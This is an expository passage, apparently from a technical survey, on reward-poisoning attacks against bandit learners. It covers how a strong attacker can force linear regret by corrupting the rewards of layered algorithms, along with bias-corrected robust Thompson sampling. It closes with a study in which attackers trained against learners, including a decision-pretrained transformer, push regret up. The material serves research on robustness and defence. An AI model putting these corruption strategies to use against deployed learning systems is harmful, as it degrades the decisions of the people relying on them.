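In the example with 100 planned plays, a strong attacker waits until the learner draws the best arm and lowers its reward by 1 on 50 of those plays, which lowers the arm's average by about 0.5. A weak attacker who prepared the same change in 50 rounds would lower the average by about 0.005, and would need about 5,000 rounds to match the strong attacker. The proof by Gupta and colleagues relies on their stated condition that the corruption in a round must not depend on the learner's draw in that round.

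The layers fail in a similar way. A strong attacker may not see which layer the learner has picked, but can sometimes infer it from the arm played. Once the fast layers have dropped the best arm, any further play of that arm must come from a slower layer. The attacker can then lower only those rewards until the slower layer drops the arm too. Each layer requires corruption of order log T when the gap is fixed, and there are about log T layers, so a total of order (log T)² should be enough to force linear regret.

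No better proof could extend these bounds to strong attackers. Without corruption, BARBAR's regret grows only as a power of log T. He and colleagues' result implies that a strong attacker with a budget of that order can force linear regret, whereas BARBAR's bound, if it held against this attacker, would limit regret to logarithmic factors.

The objection doesn't apply to smoothed responses, because Zuo's proof holds even if the attacker sees every random draw. The proof requires only that each arm be played a minimum number of times, and the attacker can't reduce that number.

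### Allowing for bias in Thompson sampling

Robust Thompson sampling also has a guarantee against a strong attacker, but it depends on a limit on C. In their 2024 paper on the method, Xu and colleagues leave the amount of randomness as it is and move the centre of each draw. After N_i plays of arm i with observed rewards that add up to S_i, the learner draws from a normal distribution with

mean (S_i + C̄)/(N_i + 1) and variance 1/(N_i + 1).

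C̄ is the most corruption the method is designed to handle. An attacker with a budget of C can lower S_i by at most C, so if C̄ is at least C, the correction offsets the largest possible reduction. With C̄ = 0, the method is ordinary Gaussian Thompson sampling.

For example, suppose the better arm has a true mean of 0.8 and the target has one of 0.5. The learner has played the better arm 50 times and the target 1,000 times. The attacker has taken 25 units from the better arm's rewards, so they add up to about 15 instead of 40.

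| | Centre for the better arm | Centre for the target | Chance of playing the better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | 0.29 | 0.50 | 8% |
| With C̄ = 25 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 96% |

The draws are equally wide in both rows, so the whole improvement comes from allowing for bias. Allowing for bias also works without randomness. For a learner that knows C, Lykouris and colleagues make ordinary arm elimination robust by widening its confidence intervals to account for the corruption.

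The correction has a cost because it raises every arm's centre, including those of bad arms. With C̄ = 25, an arm that is worse by 0.3 can look as good as the best one until it has had about 83 plays, which costs the learner about 25 units of reward. Each worse arm adds a similar loss, whether or not anyone is attacking. For rewards between 0 and 1 and C ≤ C̄, Xu and colleagues prove that expected regret is at most

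O( √(NT ln N) + N·C̄ + N ).

If C is unknown, setting C̄ to √(T ln N / N) keeps the bound at order √(NT ln N) when T is at least N. For ten arms and a million rounds, C̄ is about 480. If C exceeds C̄, the only guarantee left is the trivial one that regret can't exceed T.

The theorem is also of little use for runs of practical length, because its proof contains a constant of more than 10²⁹. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the constant is large and use simulations to argue that regret is much lower in practice. In simulations with five arms, 5,000 rounds and a corruption budget of 25, the regret of ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling kept rising quickly under two attacks, while the robust version's regret grew slowly after an initial period.

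### A comparison under learned attacks

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026; first posted in 2025) compares UCB, Thompson sampling, a robust version of each, and a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) under attackers that learn from experience. DPT is a neural network trained on many bandit problems to predict the best arm from a record of plays and rewards. On a new problem, its parameters stay fixed and it learns only from the growing record. Another version, AT-DPT, also trains against attackers that improve alongside it.

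Each problem has five arms and lasts 500 rounds. The true means are random numbers between 0 and 1, and rewards are normally distributed with σ = 0.3. The attacker chooses a fixed alteration for each arm, and in each round the learner has a 40% chance of receiving the altered reward. The attacker incurs a penalty if the combined size of the five alterations (the square root of the sum of their squares) exceeds a budget of 3. This budget doesn't limit the total change over the run. The attacker tries to reduce the learner's true reward, not to promote a particular arm.

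The table shows average regret over ten repetitions. Choosing arms uniformly at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Learner | No attack | Random alterations | Attacker trained against this learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust UCB, tuned | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| Robust Thompson sampling, tuned | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
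| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

Thompson sampling's random draws gave it no visible advantage over UCB against a trained attacker. Their 95% confidence intervals, about ±4 and ±3, overlap. Robust UCB, which ignores the highest and lowest rewards from each arm, did only slightly better.

The result for robust Thompson sampling depends on tuning. Sasnauskas and colleagues found that it did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling with both recommended settings, a C̄ of about 120 for known corruption and 12.7 for unknown corruption. The table uses C̄ = 0.5, which they chose for this task. With C̄ = 12.7, regret was about 49 even without an attack, close to the 51 expected if each of the four worse arms added C̄ to the regret. The experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's bound is almost uninformative here. With C̄ = 120, the term N·C̄ alone is 600, more than the number of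 rounds.

AT-DPT did far better under trained attacks, but unlike the standard algorithms, it had trained on problems of the same kind, with a source that supplied the correct arm. It could therefore learn to recognise implausible rewards, such as those altered by 3, which is ten times the noise level σ. Sasnauskas and colleagues attribute its success to this prior knowledge and to a correction for the corruption, which is again an allowance for bias. They do not prove that the method is robust.

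The protection also depends on the kind of attack used in training. The regret of an AT-DPT model trained only against fixed alterations rose from about 23 to 88 when the attacker could adapt to the learner's past plays. Training against adaptive attackers lowered that regret to 37, but raised regret from about 14 to 21 when there was no attack.

The trained attackers aren't worst-case opponents either. In a separate test, Thompson sampling had a regret of 94 when the attacker's budget was 3 but only 65 when it was 5, although an attacker with the larger budget could have made the same alterations. A better attacker could therefore do more damage than these regret figures show.
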